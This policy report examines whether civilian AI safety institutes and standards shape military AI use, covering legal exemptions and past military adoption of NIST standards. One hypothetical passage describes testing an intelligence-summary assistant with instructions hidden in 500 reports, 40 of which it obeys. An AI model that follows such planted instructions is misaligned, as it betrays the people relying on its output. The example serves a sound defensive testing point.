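# Can civilian AI safety institutions shape how militaries use AI?

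## What are civilian AI safety institutions, and what would it mean for them to shape military practice?

A civilian AI safety institution is a public body outside the defence ministry that tests AI models or writes standards and guidance for them. Governments founded the first of these bodies in late 2023, mainly to study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Armed forces also use AI, sometimes the same commercial models, but most AI rules do not apply to military use. People disagree about whether the civilian bodies still change what armed forces do, and about what should count as a change.

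### Who they are and what powers they have

Britain and the United States each set up an institute around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to link such institutes in a network. The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists eleven members: the European Union, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The network has no power over anyone, but its members compare testing methods and publish shared practices, and some sign agreements in pairs. In May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on what frontier models can do and possibly exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

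The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, often before release, and publishes research on their risks. It was set up without a statutory right to access models, so developers grant it access by agreement.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Much of the work that NIST lists for the centre is model evaluation, and most of the rest is guidance on how to evaluate. In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It has also run joint tests with UK AISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices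 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the centre's draft on "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help, for instance in making a weapon. Outside partners build some of the tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of test tasks from the company Scale AI that should help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry.

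None of this obliges a developer to do anything. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains the centre, told an awards ceremony in May 2025 that the government would check whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, which is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the text.

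Of the civilian AI safety institutions, the EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers over developers. The European Commission created it in 2024 to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, and the Commission can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. But the Act exempts military, defence and national security uses of AI, so it gives the Office no similar power over armies.

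### Evaluation, TEVV and assurance

Civilian institutes and defence ministries both test AI, and they use overlapping words for different activities.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, usually run before anyone has decided on a specific use for it. An institute might give a model several hundred questions about dangerous chemistry and score the answers. The result describes the model but does not show whether a given hospital or brigade should use it.

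Defence organisations use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to assess systems built for a particular job. In verification, testers check the system against its written specification, such as a requirement that the software process an image in two seconds. In validation, they check whether it works in its intended use. This is harder, because a system can meet its whole specification and still fail when a tired operator uses it over a bad radio link. Civilian bodies use the term TEVV too. NIST runs a consortium of outside organisations, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists a task group working on a "zero draft" about AI TEVV, a first text that standards bodies can adopt and develop.

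Assurance is broader than either. It is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system, and the process of producing them. The evidence can include evaluation scores, TEVV results, maintenance records and the design of the controls around the system. It becomes assurance when an argument connects it to a claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use".

### From "safety" to "security"

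Both the British and the American institute began with "safety" in their names, and both have lost it.

Britain moved first when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The announcement, reproduced by the defence and aerospace trade association ADS in *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), committed the institute to work on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not cover bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI. It is hard to judge how much of this was new, because the official statements conflict. Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but said in the same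 passage that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

The American change was messier. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word "safety" and said the institute's responsibilities would stay largely the same. Days later, in June, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", he complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Although this suggested a break with the past, MacKenzie's response for an advocacy group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's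 core mission under a new name".

The name CAISSI came with a much wider campaign to rename AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI within the following two weeks. The exact day is unclear, but Reuters was using the new name by 12 October. The new term covers the same technology, because the order defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence until Congress provides another (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026).

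The centre's duties barely moved either. Set the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* beside Lutnick's list of 2025 and the same six items appear, with "SI" for "AI" and one NIST laboratory no longer mentioned by name. Two of the items matter most for the military question. CAISSI is to "lead unclassified evaluations of SI capabilities that may pose risks to national security", with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. And it is to coordinate with other agencies, among them the Department of Defense (DoD), "to develop evaluation methods, as well as conduct evaluations and assessments". (The DoD has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

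This gives the centre a narrow way into defence. The word "unclassified" excludes much military work, since the data, the missions and often the systems themselves are secret. The listed risks are mostly things that a criminal or a hostile state might do with a commercial model, and they don't include mistakes that an American headquarters might make with the same model. CAISSI can coordinate with a department, but nothing in its mandate allows it to inspect a military system or hold one back.

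The centre's influence within its own government is also uncertain. In 2025 CIO Dive noted concern about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the centre's director resigned in July 2026 after three months and that NIST's director took over as acting head. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The move could help the centre in dealings with the Pentagon, because the White House can settle disputes between departments and NIST cannot. It could equally reduce the independence that makes outside testing valuable.

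### What armed forces use AI for

"Military AI" ranges from office work to autonomous weapons. Office staff draft memos, search regulations and summarise reports with much the same language models that companies use. In logistics, software predicts when an engine part will wear out or how much fuel a unit will need. In intelligence, models sort through more images, intercepts and documents than analysts could read. Targeting support builds on intelligence and adds a recommendation about whom or what to strike. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action.

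Some of the named systems are near the violent end of that range. The Pentagon's central AI office, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, supports the Maven Smart System, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Maven gathers imagery and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff find possible targets. The magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military used Lavender, a program that combines data sources to pick out suspected militants, and that Lavender identified tens of thousands of targets in Gaza. The Israeli military denies several parts of that report.

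Civilian influence probably weakens along this range. If a headquarters uses a commercial language model for paperwork, a civilian institute may already have tested that model, and its findings apply with little adjustment. But no civilian institute has a reason to test the guidance software in an attack drone, and the software's maker may never have worked with such an institute.

### The complaint that the institutes leave the military out

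In spring 2024, while governments were still announcing new AI safety institutes, Marietje Schaake, international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, wrote in the Financial Times article *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions* that it was remarkable that "none of these bodies govern the military use of AI", when battlefields were already showing what AI safety risks look like. The EU had exempted military systems from its AI Act, the White House had excluded national security systems from much of its executive order on AI, and Congress had done nothing. A number of countries supported a political declaration on responsible military use, but she considered it "no more than that: a declaration". The two main democratic blocs therefore had no new binding rules on military AI and, in her view, no moral authority to ask others for restraint.

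Schaake worried partly about the technology itself. Soldiers may trust a system because it looks impartial, even when it is systematically imprecise. States sell AI-enabled weapons without evidence that those weapons can meet the legal duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep harm to civilians proportionate. She also thought the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, because the same tools serve both kinds of buyers. She wanted binding international rules and looked to the United Nations for them.

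Schaake was right on the narrow point that no civilian institute governs military AI, and the renamings have not changed that. But the American and British institutes do not govern civilian AI either. Any influence they have over companies comes from voluntary tests and guidance. If that approach can work on companies, it might also work on militaries, and Schaake's argument does not rule this out. This is usually called spillover, the adoption of a civilian standard or method by a body that has no duty to follow it. Her last point, that the line between civilian and military tools is blurred, makes spillover more plausible, because methods developed for civilian tools can also be applied to military ones.

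### Three levels of influence

A civilian standard can change a military's documents, its tests, or its decisions to field, restrict or withdraw a system. Only changes to tests and decisions count here as useful influence.

Suppose an army buys a chat assistant to summarise intelligence reports. A civilian institute has published a method for checking whether such assistants obey instructions that an enemy could hide in a document.

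A civilian institute may influence military documents without changing practice. Suppose the defence ministry cites the institute's method in its new AI handbook, but the army's testers never open the handbook and run the same acceptance tests as last year. The assistant is then as risky as before, even though the handbook has improved.

The testers follow the method and plant instructions in 500 sample reports. The assistant obeys 40 of them, but the army still fields it on schedule.

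*Decisions.* The army sees the figure of 40 in 500 and stops using the assistant on reports from outside the army's staff until the supplier fixes the fault.

The second case matters even if nobody acts on the test, because the army has learned something and a commander, an auditor or a member of parliament can later ask why it went ahead. A citation in a handbook gives them much less basis for asking. A stricter reader might still accept only the last case, with some justification, because a test protects people only if someone acts on it.

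Influence in this sense can speed up military use of AI as well as restrain it. For example, a good civilian test might persuade a cautious army to field a system sooner. There is no influence if the army had already planned the same test or restriction and added the civilian citation afterwards, though this is often difficult for outsiders to rule out.

The public evidence is also uneven. Ministries publish handbooks, but they seldom publish test reports and rarely explain why a commander held a system back. The Pentagon may be becoming less open. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging it to tell the public more about its renamed AI office, as the office had done under its old name. Changed documents are therefore by far the easiest kind of influence to find, and a lack of public evidence for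 the other two kinds is only weak evidence that they did not happen.

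## What do the military exemptions exclude, and what still applies?

The exemptions free armed forces from most civilian AI rules when they use AI for military purposes, but do less for military suppliers. A company that also sells the same product to civilians usually has to follow the civilian rules for it, and a developer of general-purpose models has duties regardless of who its customers are. Each law sets the boundary of its exemption differently.

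### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

*Article 2* of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. It also covers systems that are not offered in the EU but whose output goes to users there only for those purposes. For example, an American image-analysis service that worked only for a European army would be exempt.

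Without the word "exclusively", a manufacturer could escape the Act by finding one military customer. *Recital 24*, a passage of the preamble that guides how courts read the article, covers the main cases. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, it has to comply. If someone later uses a military system for another purpose, such as policing or humanitarian work, the Act applies to that use even if it is temporary, and the new user has to make sure the system complies. But if an army uses a civilian product for military purposes, with or without changes, that use stays outside the Act.

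A supplier that offers an AI system for even one civilian purpose falls under the Act, but an army's military use of that system stays exempt whatever the supplier does. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* illustrate this with remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. A company that offers such a system for both law enforcement and national security has to comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency that uses the system to gather intelligence does not.

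The Commission also reads "national security" narrowly. It follows the EU's Court of Justice, which applies the term to threats that could seriously destabilise a state or endanger its population, such as terrorism, but not to road safety or the running of the courts. A government cannot set EU law aside just by invoking the term. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, fall under the Act.

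### Two exclusions in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security, but it must still conduct them consistently with international human rights law and with respect for democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, without that condition. The European Commission (2025) traced the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, which has kept defence out of the organisation's remit since 1949.

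On paper, intelligence services must meet a condition that armies do not, but the difference is smaller in practice because the condition mostly repeats states' obligations under other treaties, many of which also bind armies. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) treats the security clause as a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the official explanation, it covers every type of entity. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, finds the clause hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion.

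### National security systems in the United States

American law exempts only certain types of computer system, so civilian rules still cover some of the DoD's use of AI. The federal information security statute defines a national security system as one that holds classified information or serves intelligence work, cryptology, the command of forces, a weapon or the direct fulfilment of a military mission. Routine business software for payroll, logistics or personnel does not count as mission-critical, even when the military runs it.

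The statute also gives the Secretary of Defense authority over some other sensitive defence systems. The White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022) put both groups under one set of cybersecurity rules. President Trump rescinded it through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which again gives national security systems their own committee and "National Manager".

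The main civilian rules for AI are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it, write an impact assessment, and stop using the AI if they cannot meet the minimum practices. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo exempts AI in national security systems but covers the military departments as agencies, so an army office that used AI to screen civilian job applicants would probably have to follow it.

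Outsiders would have trouble checking whether the office did. The DoD does not have to publish an AI strategy or the inventory of AI uses that M-25-21 requires of most other agencies. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the minimum practices, although the agency should normally publish a summary of each waiver. A companion memo on purchasing also has an exception for national security acquisitions, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

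Some rules still apply to the exempt systems. In a footnote, Vought refers agencies to the DoD's own policies, including its directive on autonomy in weapons. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) goes a little further on information security. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to draw on the guidance for them anyway. This could help spread civilian standards into defence, as similar encouragement helped to do with NIST's cybersecurity standards, but agencies don't have to use the guidance for these systems.

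### South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, has a similar clause. According to an overview from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, the Act does not apply to AI developed or used solely for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree. "Solely" means roughly the same as "exclusively" in the EU text. But the South Korean government can decide by decree which systems qualify, whereas in the EU a court makes the final decision.

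The contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows that the statute exempting defence AI also has an article on the country's civilian AI Safety Institute. APC (2025), a network of digital rights groups, counts the exemption among the Act's disputed parts, along with its weak penalties and its lack of any prohibited uses.

### Why states want the exemptions

The simplest reason for the European exemption is that the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states alone, and the legislators relied on this in recital 24. They would have risked losing in court if they had tried to regulate intelligence agencies. This explains why the EU held back, but it gives national parliaments, which do have the power, no reason to leave the same gap.

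Sovereignty also had political support. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) reports that France, supported by Italy and Sweden, led efforts to widen the security exemption so that AI surveillance in public spaces could stay outside the Act when a government invokes national security. The Centre, a think tank, complains that the clause combines two separate problems: surveillance at home, where governments wanted few restrictions, and targeting in war, which legislators left to the law of armed conflict.

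The legislators argued in recital 24 that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI and lethal force in war. Leaving war to that law is reasonable if it can regulate these uses adequately. The Centre doubts that it can, because the law of armed conflict applies in principle but has no rules made for algorithmic decisions in combat, and states have been slow to add any. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did so. Roughly 60 states had endorsed its predecessor in 2024.

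Secrecy is the most practical reason for exempting military AI. Civilian AI laws often require developers to register or document their systems, and an enemy could learn from a register. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, points out that keeping military models off a register may not be enough, since an enemy could study the entries for the commercial models they are built on. Still, secrecy is a better argument for closed registers and inspectors with security clearances than for having no outside rules.

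### Objections from two directions

Civil society groups think the exemptions are too broad. When the AI Act was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, objected that the drafters had not made clear what "military purposes" meant or how they differed from defence. In *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, ECNL and the campaign Stop Killer Robots worry that governments could deploy intrusive AI whenever they invoke national security.

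Vogiatzoglou makes a more technical objection, that the AI Act's exemption contradicts a 2020 Court of Justice judgment on data from telecoms companies. The court held that the national security exception covers only what state bodies do by themselves, and that EU law applies once a government imposes duties on private companies in a field of EU law. The AI Act exempts activities "regardless of the type of entity", which includes private firms. A judgment in her favour would narrow the security part of the exemption. It would probably affect the military part less, since the 2020 case concerned surveillance and not the equipment of armed forces.

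People closer to defence worry that the exemptions protect them too little. Encompass' *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* argues that an exclusively military category is hard to apply, because useful AI often starts with commercial providers and reaches armies later. Cheverton argues more broadly, in a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, that the boundaries of such exemptions are porous at best. Civilian rules can change which products are on the market and what they cost, and judges can interpret civilian law in ways that affect defence. She still wants defence ministries to align their technical standards with civilian ones and adopt civilian safety tools, because doing so would save money.

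The two camps want opposite things, but both recognize that the military exemptions do not keep civilian rules and military AI apart.

### Duties on developers, whoever the customer is

The clearest case is the general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. EU law distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, the finished product with an interface that people use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that a general-purpose model can be part of a system without being a system itself.

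The military exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while two later paragraphs of the article, which exempt research, mention "AI systems or AI models". The legislators evidently knew how to exempt models and did not do so for the military. On this reading, even if armies are among the buyers, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, and also has to evaluate it and test it against attack if it is among the most capable. A developer can hardly avoid these duties by choosing another sales channel, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through a programming interface, a download, the cloud or another product as placing a model on the market. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Hamamoto, 2026, *Complete Guide*).

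No court has tested this reading. A developer that trained a model for one defence ministry and offered it to nobody else could argue that the model falls under the general reservation for national security. That argument looks weak for the commercial models that armies now buy.

In the United States, two states, California and New York, put duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. These duties still apply to developers with Pentagon contracts. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer must consider whether its model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not what might go wrong in a lawful American military operation that uses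 the same model. New York's RAISE Act, which draws on the California law and takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on large developers rather than their customers.

Older laws also apply to suppliers. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law still applies when a security agency's AI uses personal data collected by a private company, such as an internet provider. Export controls cover "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with possible military uses, and an exporter may need a licence precisely because the buyer is an army. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, from a company that sells compliance software, notes that EU export licensing has no military exemption. Licensing controls who gets a product but doesn't show whether the product works safely.

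### The law of armed conflict and weapons reviews

Armed forces are bound by the duties to protect civilians that Schaake invoked, whatever technology a commander uses. Cheverton adds that domestic civil law can still matter outside military operations, for example in a dispute over who is liable when a contractor's software fails.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they develop or buy, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under DoD policy.

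A weapons review is the nearest military counterpart to a civilian check before sale, but the state reviews its own weapons, usually through ministry lawyers, and seldom publishes the result. The lawyers ask whether the weapon can be used lawfully, so a system with a high error rate might pass if commanders restrict it to the open sea. Much military AI may also fall outside the duty to review. A program that summarises intelligence reports is not obviously a weapon or a means of warfare, even if a mistake in a summary later contributes to a strike.

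### A drone camera and a language model

Suppose a European company builds a vision system that detects people and vehicles in drone footage, and sells it only to an army. The AI Act does not apply, but the army's contract sets the tests, and if the system helps to select targets, the defence ministry's lawyers may review it as part of a weapon.

Three years later the company offers the same system to a national border police force. The Act covers this purpose, so the company has to comply like any civilian supplier. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people. The company therefore needs a risk management process, suitable training data, technical documentation and provision for human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. For this category the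 company carries out the assessment itself, without involving an outside body.

According to Modulos, the Act's duties for listed high-risk uses apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the revisions to the timetable and other parts of the Act, noting that technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. A police force that bought the system today would have to respect the Act's bans but would not yet have a legal right to demand the high-risk assessment.

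How the police get the system also matters. If the army lent its drones to the border police, they, as the new user, would have to make sure that the system complied, and the Commission expects them to check this before the first civilian use. Arguing that guarding a frontier is national security would not usually exempt them, because the Commission's guidelines count police use as law enforcement even when it protects public security. Vogiatzoglou still expects some governments to try this argument, because the court's distinction between national and public security is hard to apply.

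Suppose another company licenses a general-purpose language model to both the army and the border police. The company's duties began when it first offered the model in the EU, and these licences don't change them. The army builds a tool on the model to summarise intelligence, and that tool is exempt because its purpose is exclusively military. The police build one to assess whether travellers pose a security risk. That is another listed high-risk use, so their tool has to meet the requirements.

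The vision system thus comes under civilian rules only when it is transferred, while the language model was under them before the army bought it. The army learns more from civilian law about the language model than about the vision system, but only about the model in general. It learns nothing from the Act about whether the army's own summaries are reliable.

### Does the check at the crossing come too late?

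Critics doubt that the company in the drone example could make an old military system fit for civilian use. Raluca Besliu (2026) collects their arguments in the Tech Policy Press article *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that by the time a system enters the civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data, trained the model or chose their assumptions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that developers may have trained the system under conditions that would fail EU standards. Military training data can be secret, or reflect one operation and its enemy.

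Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that military AI is already subject to rules. Defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards, which he calls "de facto mandatory". No AI statute imposes these standards, but a supplier that ignores them won't get the contract.

Gambula is right that military systems have already been tested, but this only partly answers Ajanovic. A defence buyer wants to know whether the system finds vehicles in bad weather and works with the buyer's other equipment. A civilian regulator also needs to know whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups of travellers than others, which the army may never have tested. Slijper was not persuaded either, because military systems keep changing and would need continuing checks.

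If missing records prevent a supplier from showing that a system complies, the Act bars it from selling the system for the high-risk civilian use. A late check therefore need not harm the public if someone enforces the rule. But enforcement is hard to count on when the supplier assesses itself and the authorities may be reluctant to refuse a product that their own army trusts.

The gap is more awkward because the EU itself funds military AI. The European Defence Fund supports FaRADAI, an €18 million project on adaptive AI that involves the German company Hensoldt, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on military cyber defence led by the Spanish company Indra. Both companies also develop products with civilian uses. Vogiatzoglou maintains that systems from EU-funded security research must respect EU law, but Besliu found no EU institution with authority to track them once a project ends.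 A Commission spokesperson told her that the fund's role is limited to research and development.

Ajanovic wants safeguards on military AI from the start. The current rules could encourage something similar without requiring it, because a company that hopes to sell to the police later would save itself trouble by keeping records that meet civilian standards while it works for the army. Vogiatzoglou suspects that separate versions for security customers may not be profitable. But Besliu gives no example of a company that has built a military system to civilian requirements for this reason. Neither Hensoldt nor Indra has said what internal controls separate its military work from its civilian products.

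## Have militaries adopted civilian technical standards before?

Militaries have adopted civilian standards several times. The closest precedent for AI is from 2014, when the DoD replaced its own process for approving computer systems with NIST's, although NIST had no authority over national security systems. Civil aviation and the US purchasing reforms of the 1990s provide two other examples. Civilian standards have also failed to carry over, most clearly when Congress exempted the armed forces from parts of environmental law.

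### How NIST's security controls became military rules

NIST Special Publication 800-37 describes the Risk Management Framework. Under it, an agency rates how much harm a breach of a system would do, chooses security controls to match, installs and checks them, and asks a senior official to accept the remaining risk. Special Publication 800-53 catalogues hundreds of these controls, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. The DoD meanwhile ran its own process, DIACAP.

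Defence officials helped to write the civilian documents years before they had to follow them. According to InformationWeek's *Defense Department Adopts NIST Security Standards*, the switch began when Ron Ross of NIST, the framework's principal architect, took charge of an interagency group called the Joint Task Force Transformation Initiative, more than five years before 2014. The group included the DoD, the intelligence agencies, NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for those systems. In 2009 they produced the first revision of the catalogue that was meant for all of them.

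The CNSS also wrote a companion document, Instruction 1253, on how to apply the catalogue to national security systems. It differs from NIST's approach mainly in how it uses a system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under NIST's rule for ordinary systems, the highest of the three ratings decides the level of protection for the whole system, while Instruction 1253 keeps the ratings separate. Suppose a military weather service sends pilots forecasts that are not secret but must be correct and must reach them. Under NIST's rule, the service would get strict secrecy controls that it doesn't need. Under Instruction 1253, it can choose strong controls for accuracy and availability and light ones for secrecy.

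This adaptation took time. RMF Today (2014), a training firm's newsletter, complained early that year that the two bodies were "out of sync", because Instruction 1253 still used the catalogue's third revision when NIST was already on the fourth.

The Department of Defense made all this compulsory on 12 March 2014. Its *Risk Management Framework (RMF) for DoD Information Technology (IT)* (2014), also called Instruction 8510.01, abolished DIACAP and covered both ordinary information systems and "platform IT", the computers built into things like weapons and vehicles. Owners of either kind had to rate their systems under Instruction 1253, apply the matching controls from NIST's catalogue, and check those controls using NIST's assessment procedures and some DoD guidance. InformationWeek reported that new DIACAP approvals were to end within six months and that existing ones had to move to the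 new framework within three and a half years.

The order also requires each system to have an authorising official, who must be a government employee and can deny it permission to operate. DoD organisations have to comply with a denial. CTTSO, a Pentagon office that funds counter-terrorism prototypes, warned developers that a project that failed the requirements might not go into operation until they fixed the weaknesses. So the NIST material changed what testers did and gave officials grounds to stop a system. How often officials have done so is unknown, because the DoD does not publish a count of refusals.

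This was only partly spillover. The DoD already had a legal duty, cited in the instruction, to "meet or exceed" the information security standards set by the White House budget office and the Commerce Department. Adopting NIST's framework for payroll and other ordinary systems was therefore partly legal compliance. Spillover in the strict sense happened with national security systems, where no civilian agency could have required its use. Even there, the defence and intelligence agencies received the catalogue through the CNSS, a body they already recognised.

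They also had a practical reason to want common rules. Chabrow noted in *CIO Explains Switch to NIST Model Widely Used in Government* that defence, intelligence and civilian agencies would be using the same risk management standards for the first time. Under the DoD instruction, agencies should accept each other's approvals wherever possible and document any refusal. A company that sells the same email system to the Army and the Treasury could reuse much of its evidence. Chabrow also pointed to a forecast that NIST's guidance would save the government millions, though a forecast is weaker evidence than an audit.

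### How much did the 2025 overhaul keep?

Pentagon officials later turned against the framework and spent months vowing to "blow up" the process, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, with five phases and ten tenets. In the announcement, which does not mention NIST, the department criticised the old framework as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and promised continuous, automated checks.

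The new construct is much closer to the old framework than the announcement suggests. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the department's chief information officer, labels the five phases with the steps of NIST's framework:

| Phase of the 2025 construct | Steps of NIST's framework |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select |
| Build | Implement |
| Test | Assess |
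| Onboard | Authorize |
| Operations | Monitor |

These are all seven steps in the current edition of Special Publication 800-37, in their original order.

It is harder to establish what will happen to the control catalogue. One of the ten tenets is "critical controls", meaning those that matter most to cybersecurity, so programme offices may concentrate on a shorter list. The Army was already moving that way, and a U.S. Army (2025) memo describes giving priority to controls that address known threats. But MeriTalk's statement that the construct "replaces" the old framework goes further than the department's published rules. The DoD reissued Instruction 8510.01 in 2022, and it was still on the chief information officer's policy list, DoW CIO's *Library*, in July 2026. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by CSIAC, a DoD information centre, records no replacement up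 to August 2026.

The available evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that the DoD kept the whole NIST process and, at least on paper, the catalogue of controls, but changed how and when people check those controls. Under the old practice, an official might approve a system based on its security at a single point in time. The 2025 chart includes automated monitoring and a watch officer who can disconnect a risky system.

 

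The department's newest software rules, from September 2026, refer only to "risk management processes" and don't list Instruction 8510.01 as a reference, which may mean the department will replace that instruction.

### Contractors keep the standard and lose the inspectors

The DoD has been less willing to accept the burden of outside checks. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information must follow another NIST document, Special Publication 800-171. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, the DoD planned to require many of them to get a certificate from an independent assessor, in a phase due to begin in November 2026.

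In July 2026 the DoD suspended Phase 2 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. Contractors must still assess themselves, but they will not need third-party certificates (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued that the change removes costly bureaucracy without weakening the focus on cybersecurity (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). The department's review of the program may still bring back some outside checks. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force in charge had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

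Davies may be right about the cost, particularly for small suppliers. But a company that assesses itself has an interest in passing, which is why the DoD planned independent certificates. CMMC also shows that a ministry can adopt a civilian standard and then fall behind when the standard is revised. CSIAC noted in February 2025 that the programme still used the second revision of the NIST document, which NIST had withdrawn when it published the third.

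### The Perry memorandum

Defense Secretary William Perry attempted a much broader change twenty years before the switch to NIST's framework. In the early 1990s the DoD maintained tens of thousands of military specifications and standards, which often kept it from buying cheaper and newer commercial products, especially electronics. Perry's memorandum of 29 June 1994 made military specifications a last resort that required a waiver. Programme offices were instead to state the performance they needed and leave the design to the supplier, or use a civilian standard if that was impracticable.

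Officials complied, and over the following years the department cancelled thousands of military documents and adopted many civilian standards. The waiver requirement was probably a major reason, because an official who wanted to keep a military specification now had to justify it to a superior.

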